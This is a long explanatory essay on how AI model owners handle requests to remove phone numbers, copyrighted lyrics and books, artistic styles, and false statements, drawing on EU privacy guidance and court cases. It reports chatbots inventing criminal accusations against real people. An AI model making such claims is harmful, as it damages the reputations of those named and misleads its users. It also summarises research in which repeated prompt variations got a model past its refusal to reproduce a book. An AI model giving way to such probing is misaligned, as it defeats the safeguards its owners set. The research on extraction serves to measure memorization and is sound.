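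Keller's number might also have no protection under the law. CPPA (2024), a memo from the state's privacy agency, explains that "publicly available information" does not count as personal information, and her number was on a club's public website. An earlier draft of the bill would have denied that exemption to data that companies scrape in bulk. The California right to deletion also covers only what a business collected from the consumer, and the owner collected Keller's number from other people's websites.

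### What the 2026 drafts ask of owners

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) came out on the same day in July as the anonymization text. Both are consultation drafts. The EDPB took comments on the scraping guidelines until October 30, and the law firm Reed Smith expected no final version before the end of 2026.

The scraping draft acknowledges that current techniques can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) calls the draft unusually candid about such limits. This difficulty does not excuse owners, because the EDPB lists it among the consequences for the people concerned, which count against an owner that relies on legitimate interest. Owners therefore have more reason to be careful before they train a model on personal data.

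Much of the draft therefore concerns what happens before training. Under the draft, owners should filter out data with a recognizable format, such as phone numbers. They can also let people object before collection begins, keep an opt-out list, and leave out public online directories of contact details. In Keller's case, leaving out directories would have removed two of her three pages, and a filter for phone numbers could have caught all three. The 2024 opinion also suggests a waiting period between collecting data and training on them, to give people time to use their rights.

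The clearest instructions for a finished model concern "special categories" of data, such as health, sexual orientation and political opinions. The GDPR generally prohibits processing these, but an owner that scrapes the web will collect some by accident. In *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about search engines, the court applied the prohibition within the limits of a search engine's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB draws on this judgment, but it would let a model's owner rely on the same reasoning only if the collection was incidental and the owner took precautions throughout.

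Under the draft, an owner should delete personal data from its datasets when a person's request plausibly indicates that the data fall into a special category. If the data appear in the model's output, the owner should block them immediately, for instance with a better filter. In the longer term, it should consider unlearning. The EDPB sees unlearning as a possible alternative to filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion, which approximate methods do not yet do.

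### When an owner says it cannot comply

An owner might tell Keller that it can't find her in the model. The GDPR does not require a controller to gather extra information just to identify someone, and France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has suggested that owners may often be able to show that they cannot identify a person within a model. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that reading this broadly would create a dangerous loophole. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB suggests that owners let people report memorized data together with the prompts that produce them. If Keller sends a prompt that makes the model give out her number, the owner can check her complaint without searching billions of parameters.

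The other common answer to an erasure request is that retraining costs too much. According to Graßhoff and colleagues, the CNIL accepts that an owner may in principle reject a request for this reason. But some legal scholars argue that Article 17 entitles people to full retraining, because no other method comes with a proven guarantee. According to Francis and colleagues, an EDPB task force on ChatGPT said in 2024 that technical impossibility does not justify breaking the GDPR.

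Cost is a better reason to delay retraining than to refuse Keller's request altogether. The CNIL is lenient about retraining, but it treats filters as a fallback for when other measures would be disproportionate.

Few decisions against model owners test these positions. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. The authority also ordered OpenAI to run a public information campaign, but not to remove anyone's data from a model. No European authority appears to have ordered the owner of a large language model to remove one person's data from the model's parameters.

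### Matching the remedy to the harm

Hutson and colleagues would resolve much of this through proportionality. They regard unlearning as a partial remedy and think owners should also collect less data and submit to outside oversight. Even a model that passes technical tests may keep traces of a person's data, so unlearning may formally comply with privacy law without giving people the control the law is meant to protect.

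They also recommend combining heavier and lighter methods. A model's owner would reserve exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests, because it leaves a record that an auditor can check. It would use filters for everyday safety, because they don't slow the service. A leaked psychiatric file would then justify much more effort than Keller's number would.

Owners may call the cheapest measure proportionate. The EDPB lists four factors for authorities to consider when choosing a measure: the risks to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. Cost is only part of the last factor, so an owner that cites it should also explain what risks the person faces in the meantime.

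### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer" and instead broke off with an error message. OpenAI fixed the problem within days and said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT still could not write several other names, including those of an American law professor and an Australian mayor who had both complained about false statements.

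Many people are called David Mayer. One of them, a theater historian who died in 2023, had spent years dealing with security checks that confused him with a militant who used the name as an alias. In its draft on anonymization, the EDPB says that identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context. A common name alone may not do this, just as "the person in a black suit" may fit a dozen people on a busy street, while "the person in a black suit walking a dog" fits one.

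Suppose there are 300 women named Maria Keller, and a chatbot writes 10,000 replies a month that contain the name. Of these, 200 are about the Keller who complained, including 50 that give her phone number. The other 9,800 are about her namesakes. The owner considers three filters. The first blocks every reply that contains her name. The second blocks replies that a classifier, a program that guesses whether a reply is about this Keller, identifies as being about her. It blocks 90% of the replies about her, including 45 of the 50 with her number, but also 2% of the replies about her namesakes. The third blocks replies that contain both her name and her number, but misses two of the 50 because the model spells out the digits as words.

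| What the filter blocks | Replies blocked | Replies with her number stopped | Other replies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reply with "Maria Keller" | 10,000 | 50 of 50 | 9,950 |
| Replies the classifier thinks are about her | 376 | 45 of 50 | 331 |
| Replies with her name and her number | 48 | 48 of 50 | 0 |

Blocking the name stops 199 other replies for each one that the owner needed to stop. It also harms Keller herself, because 150 of the lost replies were harmless ones about her. The classifier is wrong about only 2% of the replies about her namesakes, but there are so many of these replies that even the classifier loses more of them than replies about her. Strangers can also use a name filter to disrupt the chatbot by putting the blocked name on a web page that it may have to summarize.

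The narrow filter works well because a phone number is a distinctive string. If Keller wanted the chatbot to stop mentioning an illness, there would be no such string to filter. Blocking replies that contain both her name and the illness would also block replies about a Dr. Maria Keller who treats it. The owner would need the classifier, probably limited to replies about health, and would have to accept some mistakes.

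### Requests that are harder to decide

Public figures keep their right to erasure, but the exception for freedom of expression and information limits it. The exception would protect the record of a mayor's expenses, but not her medical history or the address of her children's school. The model's owner should ask whether a detail helps people judge how she does her job, because almost anything about a mayor might interest somebody.

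Some records concern several people at once. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the personal data of both the candidate and the examiner. Erasing the comments at the examiner's request could deprive the candidate of the explanation for a failing grade. Suppose the sports club's page listed Keller and four other committee members. The owner could delete her line from its training data and keep the rest, because the others may want to be reachable. Where the owner cannot separate the information, as with a joint court case, it should consider what each person would lose.

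A model can also infer something about a person from data about others. The anonymization draft gives the example of a bank whose anonymous loan records show that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. The bank applies the pattern to a new applicant and rates her high risk. The rating is personal data about her, but that does not turn the old loan records into her data.

The EDPB proposes testing whether an inference depends on a person's own records with a comparison much like the one that defines unlearning. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that Keller has diabetes. If a version trained without her records also gives about 70%, the estimate comes from general patterns, but if that version gives 8%, the estimate comes largely from her records. Since a model's owner can rarely afford to train the second version, the draft also allows the owner to trace how the model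 made the inference. If that isn't possible either, the owner can try to show that general knowledge would have led to the same result.

If the estimate comes from general patterns, removing Keller's records would not help her. To prevent it, the owner would have to remove medical knowledge that many other people need. Her complaint is about how someone uses the model, so she should direct it at whoever is guessing at her health. They can stop using the model to make such estimates, or stop acting on them.

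Finally, several organizations may have handled the model that gives out Keller's number. Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model, a software company adapts it for medical practices, and a clinic uses the result as a chatbot. Graßhoff and colleagues call such derived models "models in the dark", because companies in these chains rarely know anyone more than one step away. A controller that erases data must normally notify those it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This helps if Keller writes to the developer, but the developer may not know who downloaded the model. If she writes to the clinic, it can filter its own chatbot, but the original model remains in circulation.

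Regulators disagree about how responsible the clinic is for the developer's conduct. According to the HmbBfDI, unlawful training is the developer's responsibility and does not make using the model unlawful. The EDPB expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check how the developer obtained the data, especially if a court or authority has already found an infringement. The EDPB's expectation seems right for companies that can choose between suppliers. The clinic should filter the number, pass the request on to its supplier, and tell Keller who the supplier is.

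### Which requests pass

Requests from private individuals to remove their contact details, identity numbers, or health or financial information usually pass all five questions. They have a recognized ground, the requester is the person concerned, and the target is specific. Others lose little if the owner removes only that detail. A filter is often enough at first, but the owner should also remove the material from its training data. For health data, other special categories of data, and anything leaked, the owner should also use approximate unlearning and test the result.

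A public figure can legitimately ask for private details to be removed, but not conduct in office, because voters would lose too much information. When a record involves several people, a request is legitimate for the requester's own part. A request to remove "everything about me" lacks a clear target, so the model's owner should ask which answers the person objects to before refusing. A demand to block a common name is not legitimate, because it would also block information about other people with that name and a narrower filter would work better. When a model has inferred an attribute from general patterns, the person may have a good complaint about how the inference is used, but not a case for removing the patterns.

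Keller's own request is legitimate. In Europe the law supports it, at least for the chatbot's replies. In California she may have to rely on the owner's policy, although her reasons are just as good there. The owner should block her number when it appears with her name, delete it from the three pages in the training data, and tell her that the current model may still contain it.

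## Requests about copyrighted works and artistic style

Unlike Keller, who has a claim over her phone number because it is about her, a novelist has a claim over her novel because she wrote it. Copyright protects her expression, meaning her particular choice and arrangement of words. According to Bogen and colleagues, US copyright does not extend to the ideas or facts in a work, and European law is similar. Copyright does not cover style either, so an author cannot use it to stop others from writing short sentences or unreliable narrators.

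Suppose an illustrator named Ana Reyes paints harbors at night, in flat blues with a single orange light. She can complain of copying if a model outputs her picture of three trawlers at low tide, but usually not if it outputs a different harbor in the same style, even if everyone who sees it thinks of her.

### Expression and style

Courts sometimes have to separate protected from unprotected material within a few seconds of music. In a case about the AI music generator Suno, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, examined the chorus of "Mambo No. 5 (A Little Bit of...)", which loops a riff from a 1949 recording by Pérez Prado. The court considered the riff generic because bass lines in octaves are standard in Cuban piano music and the rhythm comes from ordinary mambo accompaniment. But it protected the sung melody, which repeats one short motif over two alternating chords until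 it sounds like someone reading out a list.

A memorized text is a much stronger target for removal than a painting style. Anyone can compare the model's output with the original and count the matching words, so the requester and the model's owner can agree on what to remove. Other people also lose little, since they can still buy or borrow the original.

A style is harder to specify. LG München I recalled a case in which the EU's highest court refused copyright in the taste of a cheese spread because people's impressions of a taste are too subjective and changeable to identify a work precisely. Reyes's manner is easier to identify than a flavor, but if she asked a model's owner to remove it, someone would have to decide how blue an image could be before it counted as her style. Thorough removal would also prevent everyone else who uses the model from generating flat color and night scenes.

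Many requests concern something between a word-for-word copy and a style. US courts ask whether a suspected copy is "substantially similar" to the original's expression, and Bogen and colleagues call the common tests for this subjective. Copying a color scheme, for example, may matter for one work and not for another. A filter can catch fifty matching words in a row, but nobody can program one to recognize substantial similarity in general.

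### Copying, holding and producing

A rights-holder might object on three grounds. The model's owner copied the work when assembling the training data, the trained model may hold a copy in its parameters, and the model may produce a copy when asked.

The law can allow one of these acts and forbid another, and they call for different remedies. A filter addresses only what the model produces. If the model's owner broke the law only by downloading the song, it can delete the file and pay compensation, and altering the model may do nothing more to remedy the harm.

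In the EU, the first act is often lawful because copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information such as patterns and trends. Rights-holders can opt out of the exception. Courts disagree about the second act.

### Two judgments from Munich

GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, has brought two cases before the same chamber in Munich. The first, against OpenAI, concerned the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o without web search, for the lyrics by title. It answered with altered but clearly recognizable versions.

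In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judges first concluded that OpenAI's model had memorized song lyrics. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics, and the judges thought the texts were too long and complex for the model to have produced them by chance.

They then held that a memorized lyric is a copy in the legal sense. EU law covers copies in any form, including MP3 files, which discard much of the original sound. The judges also compared the model to a type of JPEG file that scatters a picture's information throughout the file. It therefore didn't matter to them that the lyrics were spread across the parameters, or that the parameters represent only probabilities. GEMA did not have to show which parameters held which line. The Munich judges looked at what someone could get back out of the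 model, whereas Hamburg's data protection authority reasons from the fact that a single token refers to nobody.

The exception for text and data mining did not help OpenAI. It covers copies made to analyze works, and a lyric that stays in the finished model serves no further analysis.

OpenAI objected that a user can provoke almost any output. To demonstrate this, it gave a chatbot thirteen small riddles, such as finding another word for "without breath" or working out six times six. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges agreed that a user could steer a model this way, but found that GEMA had not done so. The relevant question was how much of the output the prompt had already supplied.

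That was harder to judge in the second case, against Suno, which the court decided on July 31, 2026. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the complete lyrics of six songs, each with its title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". Suno's model generated songs with recognizably similar music to the originals, and the company argued that the prompts had provoked this. The court replied that lyrics suggest where the stresses fall in a tune, but not its pitches, harmony or speed, so the same text can become a slow ballad or a fast dance song. Since the prompts contained no melody, the melodies must have come from the model.

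### The judgment from London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over its image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty withdrew its claim about training during the trial because, as Tobitt (2025) reports, it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them.

That left a rule against importing an "infringing copy". Under UK law, this can include an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The question at trial was whether Stable Diffusion's parameters were such an article (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On November 4, 2025, the High Court accepted that an article can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But the judge found that the parameters did not store or reproduce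 Getty's photographs and so were not an infringing copy.

The conflict between the Suno ruling and the one in London is probably narrower than the direct contradiction described in The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). GEMA proved that particular songs came out of the models. Getty argued that parameters can be an infringing copy because of how Stability made them, even if they contain no actual copy. The London ruling therefore covers models that store none of the works, unlike the Munich ruling, which covers models that store some.

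Both courts may also have been right about their own facts. The Munich judges noted that researchers suspect that repetition in the training data is a main cause of memorization, and the lyrics of a hit song appear online far more often than most stock photographs do. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* quotes the Munich chamber as writing, "Not all models memorize their training data." The courts would clearly conflict if someone extracted a Getty photograph from Stable Diffusion and an English judge still held that the parameters contained no copy.

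### What the courts ordered

| Case | Outcome | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI | OpenAI must stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and in their outputs, disclose its use and revenue, and pay damages | Pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court |
| GEMA v Suno | Suno must stop training on the six works in the US, storing them in models in Germany, offering such models there, and distributing altered versions; it owes information and damages for four of the works | Time to appeal still running on September 7, 2026 |
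| Getty v Stability AI | The court dismissed the copyright claim but found some trademark infringement | Getty's appeal pending in May 2026 |

None of these rulings settles the law. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* confirms that OpenAI's case was still under appeal after the Suno ruling. In London, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, and Tobitt quotes her as saying the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. The EU's highest court may also clarify the law, since a Hungarian case before it, C-250/25, raises related questions, according to IRIS, a European legal newsletter.

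If the Munich view survives, it will change what a model's owner has to do about a memorized work. Each violation of the orders can cost up to €250,000. The orders do not prescribe a method, but a filter cannot satisfy all of them because it only keeps a lyric out of the replies. LG München I held that a copy exists even if only someone with full access to the parameters could make it perceptible. An owner who relies on approximate unlearning would have to show that even someone with that access could not recover the text.

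OpenAI asked for six months to comply. The court refused because GEMA had sent a warning letter more than a year earlier, and OpenAI had said it needed about six months to train a new model. This supports the principle that cost can delay a removal but not excuse an owner from it. The delay should be short because owners replace their models often. For example, OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany by the time of the judgment.

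The court also pointed out that OpenAI could end the problem by buying a license. Keller's request is different because she wants strangers to stop calling her, and no fee would achieve that. Many rights-holders would rather be paid than have their work removed, and GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* demands licenses and payment. A model's owner should therefore ask early whether a rights-holder wants payment or removal.

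The Suno case shows that copyright ownership can be complicated. For "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", two of the three co-authors had authorized GEMA to seek an injunction, but the third had signed nothing. The court awarded information and damages only for the other four works. It also heard a witness on whether Frank Farian was the sole composer of "Daddy Cool". A model owner does not need to investigate each request as thoroughly as a court would, but it should ask for proof of ownership, partly because some people abuse copyright notices.

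### How much of a book comes out

The Munich case involved a handful of songs, but researchers have measured memorization more systematically in books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), which the court cited, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues took 100-token passages from each book, gave a model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

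This is a demanding test, because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance completes a 50-token passage only about once in 200 attempts (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). To complete it half the time, the model must average about 98.6% per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached that level for about 42% of the first *Harry Potter* novel. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure was only 0.13%. Most of the models the researchers tested had not memorized most of the books.

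Anyone can run an open-weight model like Llama without safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models that had them. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced about 77% and 70% of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted at first, but produced about 96% after the researchers tried many slightly altered versions of the opening prompt. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%. The models' owners have since replaced them, but the results show how much of a book's text can remain in a model that has safeguards.

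The numbers for songs are rougher. GEMA entered 338 prompts for its six works, including 176 identical ones for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan" and 4 for "Mambo No. 5". It then gave the court the most striking output for each song. These figures don't give a success rate, because GEMA said other outputs infringed too.

Suppose only one attempt in 176 produces a recognizable copy. Someone who tries once has about a 0.6% chance of getting one, and someone who tries 176 times has about a 63% chance, because 1 − (175/176)^176 ≈ 0.63. A single user would rarely come across the song by accident, but Suno had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024, and with that many users even rare copies appear often. According to PPC Land, the court used this reasoning to find harm to the market for the originals. It also rejected one of GEMA's claims because a person who may need 176 attempts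 cannot get the song at a time of their choosing.

### Whether extraction should be the test

Extracting a work's text from a model is the best evidence that the model holds a copy. It requires no theory of how parameters store text, and a rights-holder can attempt it without access to the model's internals. It also comes close to measuring the harm to an author, since few people will buy a book they can get from a chatbot for free.

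The result, however, depends on how hard the tester tries. A model that passes this year's tests may fail next year when someone finds a better prompt. An owner and a rights-holder should therefore agree in advance on who will test the model and how much effort they will make. Ordinary prompts and a limited number of attempts are enough if the complaint is about what users see, but the tester should have full access to the model if the complaint is about a copy in the parameters. The owner of an open-weight model should always assume a tester with full access, because it cannot stop anyone from trying.

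Extraction also cannot address every complaint. An owner might train on a pirated library and produce a model that memorizes none of it. The writers would still have a grievance about how the owner got the books, but removing something from the parameters would not resolve it.

For text, a sensible test would combine the length of the match, the share of it that the prompt supplied, and the number of attempts. J. K. Rowling could easily meet this test for Llama 3.1 70B, which would give her good grounds to request removal from the parameters. Kadrey would have a weak case for removal with 0.13% of a novel, but he could still reasonably ask the model's owner to leave his book out of the next model or pay to use it.

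### Fair use in the United States

US law has no specific exception for data mining, so model owners rely on the defense of fair use. Courts weigh four factors in deciding whether a use is fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work the defendant took, and the effect on its market.

Two federal judges in California applied the fair use defense to language models in June 2025. One ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and stressed that the authors suing it had not claimed that the model's outputs copied their books. He also ruled that fair use did not cover downloading pirated books to build a library, and Anthropic later agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle. The other judge ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors in that case had presented too little evidence of harm to their market, but he thought that training without permission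 would often be unlawful.

The Munich court considered these two decisions when it applied US law to Suno's training, which took place in the United States. It found that all four factors weighed against fair use, and it distinguished the two cases because Suno's outputs recognizably reproduced the songs. Its view of fair use does not bind American judges, but Bogen and colleagues expect those judges to be less forgiving of outputs substantially similar to a work, unless the output parodies or comments on it.

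An American rights-holder therefore has a fairly weak case against a model owner that bought the works and whose model does not reproduce them. The case is much stronger if the owner used pirated copies or the model reproduces the works. Since fair use depends on the facts of each case, neither ruling from California gives owners general permission to train.

### Destroying a model

US copyright law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of objects used to make them. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, it asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. To succeed, a rights-holder would probably have to persuade a court that the model itself is an infringing copy or a device for producing such copies. Bogen and colleagues report that courts have so far rejected the broader argument that a model is automatically a derivative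 work of everything in its training data.

The judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases had no reason to consider ordering a model destroyed, since both had found the training lawful. Under its settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. German law also allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, but LG München I notes that a defendant can object if destruction would be disproportionate.

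That objection will usually be sound. Destroying a model because it recites nine lyrics would also destroy what it learned from millions of other texts, when the owner could instead leave the lyrics out of the next model. Destruction is easier to justify if the owner built the model largely on pirated works and refuses to retrain or pay. If destruction were never possible, such an owner could treat damages as a late and perhaps cheap license fee.

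### Mickey Mouse without Disney's pictures

A model can produce a copy even if its owner took great care with the training data. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, which allow reuse. The data therefore contained no unlicensed images from Disney, but the model learned to draw Mickey Mouse from visitors' snapshots taken at places like Disney World. A court could still find its drawings of Mickey substantially similar to Disney's character.

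Suppose Disney asks a model's owner to remove Mickey Mouse, although none of the training images came from Disney. The owner could find and remove every holiday photograph that includes the character, but the retrained model might still produce a very similar mouse based on other cartoons. Bogen and colleagues warn that preventing this might require removing images of other cartoon mice and rodents, which infringe nobody's rights.

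A filter is more precise, but like a filter for Keller's number, it has to contain some record of its target. It may recognize one drawing of Mickey Mouse and miss another. It would probably also block parodies, which are often fair use, and the 1928 version of Mickey, whose US copyright expired at the start of 2024.

Disney's legitimate target is therefore only some of the model's outputs. Whether a picture infringes may depend on what the user does with it. Bogen and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone would be liable for generating a Mickey Mouse and keeping the picture private, while someone who prints it on T-shirts takes a real risk. The model's owner can't know in advance what a user will do, so it has to settle for a rough rule. It could block plain requests for the modern character and let rights-holders report other prompts that produce him, without changing the model's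 parameters.

The example also shows that an owner accused of copying cannot rule out the plaintiff's work as the cause by retraining without it and getting the same picture, because fan art, photographs and other copies may still be in the data. A different picture would not prove the plaintiff's case either, because chance in training can also change the outputs.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was retrained without explicit images, in November 2022. The automatic filter used on the training data was so strict that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and Stability relaxed the filter for version 2.1 within weeks.

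Users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 soon noticed that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, to a prompt no longer had much effect. Many had been using his name this way, and he had protested that imitations were crowding out his own work online. His name had less effect because Stability had replaced the text encoder, the component that turns the words of a prompt into numbers for the image generator. It had not removed his paintings, as some users assumed. The old encoder had apparently learned a strong link between Rutkowski's name and his style that the new one had not.

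Aslam and colleagues are right that Stability could have removed the protesting artists' works too. The company was already filtering and retraining, so the extra cost would have been modest. Filtering these works would have been somewhat harder than filtering nudity, which a program can recognize more easily than authorship. Captions would have helped, although an image captioned with Rutkowski's name may be a fan's imitation. Stability seems to have accepted that the task was feasible, since a month later it announced that artists could opt out of the training data for version 3.

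The accident with the encoder made one painter's style hard to produce by name. It removed no paintings, and users could still describe dragons, dramatic light and loose brushwork in their own words.

### What artists can fairly ask for

Copyright does not protect the style of Reyes's blue harbors, but she may still have a moral claim. She spent twenty years developing that style, and a model's owner now sells it through a monthly subscription without having asked her permission or paid her. Clients who once commissioned her can type her name into the model instead.

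The usual answer is that style belongs to everyone. Reyes learned from other painters, who had learned from others, and none of them asked permission. If she could own flat blues, someone with an earlier claim could forbid her to use them. Large companies would gain most from such a right, because they could afford to claim whole genres and sue the illustrators who work in them. Her loss of clients doesn't establish the right either, since a human rival who learned to paint harbors might take them too.

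This answer is convincing against a demand to remove the style itself, but less convincing against her other complaints. The freedom to paint in her manner does not obviously include the freedom to copy her entire portfolio into a dataset. A student also learns from pictures without asking, but needs years to imitate one painter and then produces a few works a month, while a model can serve millions of people at once. Although this difference in scale doesn't make the style hers, it gives her a reason to ask for payment, or at least for a chance to refuse before training.

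Using an artist's name is a separate matter from imitating her style. A user who asks for a picture of a harbor "by Ana Reyes" is relying on her reputation to get a substitute for her work. She has a much stronger claim to decide who trades on her name than to control the use of a color, which she doesn't own. If a living artist objects, the model's owner can, with little effort, train the model to ignore her name in requests for pictures while still answering questions about her art. Imitating a real person's face or voice raises further claims, because it can deceive people about what that person said or did.

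If Reyes wrote to a model's owner, the owner should therefore treat each of her requests differently. If the model reproduces her three trawlers, she is entitled to have that picture blocked at once and removed from the training data. The owner should also leave the rest of her portfolio out of the next model if she asks, even if it could legally refuse. This may not achieve much, because the model could learn her style from her imitators, just as CommonCanvas learned what Mickey Mouse looks like from holiday photographs. The owner should stop offering pictures under her name. But it should refuse to remove night harbors in flat blues with an orange light, because other people have as much right to paint them as she does.

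## Requests about false statements and misinformation

Some people complain that a model's output is untrue, unlike Keller, who objects to a model giving out her real phone number, and Reyes, who objects to one reproducing a picture she painted. People often call such untrue output "misinformation", but that word covers at least four kinds of complaint, which differ in who may make them and who could show that the statement is false.

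| Kind of falsehood | Example | Who may ask for a remedy | Who can establish the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about an identifiable person | A chatbot calls an innocent man a murderer | That person or a representative | Usually that person, with official records |
| Outdated fact | A model relies on a study that a journal has since retracted | Anyone | Anyone who can point to the newer record |
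| Planted falsehood | Someone fills websites with invented claims so that models will learn them | Anyone with evidence, including the owner | Whoever can trace the pages to their source and check the claims |
| Contested public claim | A government calls an explanation of a war false | Anyone may complain, but nobody has a personal claim | No single authority |

### Correcting a false statement about a person

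The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data corrected as well as a right to have it erased. Under Article 16, the right to rectification, people can require a controller to correct inaccurate personal data about them and complete incomplete data. Even if nobody complains, Article 5(1)(d) requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay.

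The privacy organization noyb (2025) relied on Article 5(1)(d) in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year sentence. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. However, he does have three sons, the reply named his real hometown, and the age gap it gave between the boys was close to the true one.

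According to noyb, OpenAI sent Holmen a template answer when he complained. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and "fine-tune" the model (train it further) so that it produces accurate results about him. The authority does not appear to have published a decision.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, but noyb released only a screenshot of the accusation. The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. A model owner who receives a complaint like this should ask for the whole conversation, because earlier messages can influence a reply.

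Correction is easiest when there is a true value to replace the false one. In 2024 noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for someone. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI responded that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. A model's owner could also train it on the right date or have it look the date up. In Holmen's case, the right answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" is that the model has no reliable information about him. Teaching it that he is not a murderer would add an unnecessary fact about a private person.

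OpenAI also warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Joakim Söderberg, a lawyer at noyb, argues in Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* that such a disclaimer does not satisfy the GDPR. He has a good point, because the same warning appears below true and false answers, so readers can't use it to tell them apart.

### Why an invented statement has no record to delete

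Dorian, whom forum users falsely accused of fraud, could ask the model's owner to find the posts and leave them out of the next training run. Holmen probably can't request the same fix, because the accusation against him seems to have no source. noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing that could explain it.

A language model can combine patterns from many accurate texts into a false story. Private people often appear in the news because of a crime or an accident, so a model may be likely to follow an unfamiliar name with a crime story. That is only a guess about Holmen's case. In a case described by heise online, ChatGPT called a longtime court reporter a criminal because it mixed him up with the cases he had covered. The articles involved could all have been accurate, and deleting them to protect his reputation would have meant deleting his own work.

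Retraining is the wrong remedy for an invented statement because the owner has nothing to put in the forget set, and a model retrained on the same data may invent the same story or a different one. Removing the true records about Holmen could make matters worse by leaving the model with fewer accurate facts to draw on.

A filter for one false accusation has a similar weakness, because the model may invent a different one next time. The owner should instead change how the model answers questions about people. It could train the model to say when it has no information, and not to accuse a named person of a crime without a source. The system must also check that the source exists and supports the accusation, because chatbots can invent sources too.

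### Defamation suits against model owners

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputations. The claimant must show that the defendant communicated the statement to someone else, and US law also requires some degree of fault. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. The real lawsuit made no such accusation. Walters lost in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had not shown any harm that the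 law compensates. The journalist had seen repeated warnings about errors and, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, settled a suit against Meta in August 2025 and agreed to advise the company on political bias and invented statements. In October he sued Google over 22 AI outputs, which included an accusation of rape, a fictitious ex-wife and a guilty plea after a shooting. Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the suit, but the judge refused in July 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

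The ruling decides little, because at this stage the court considers only whether Starbuck could possibly win. Adams even accepted, for now, a chatbot's statement that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about Starbuck. The statement is weak evidence because it comes from one of the Google chatbots that Starbuck accuses of making things up.

Starbuck's letters to Google may matter more. He alleges that Google's legal department received two of them before any of the 22 outputs appeared. The court has not seen the letters, but if they identified the falsehoods and the responsible staff did nothing, he would have evidence of actual malice that Walters lacked. A removal request can therefore be useful even if the owner refuses it, because the owner will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

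Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have the clearest evidence of harm. An AI summary in Google's search results falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Former customers said they had canceled contracts after finding such claims through Google, according to the complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that Wolf River seeks more than $100 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to state court on procedural grounds.

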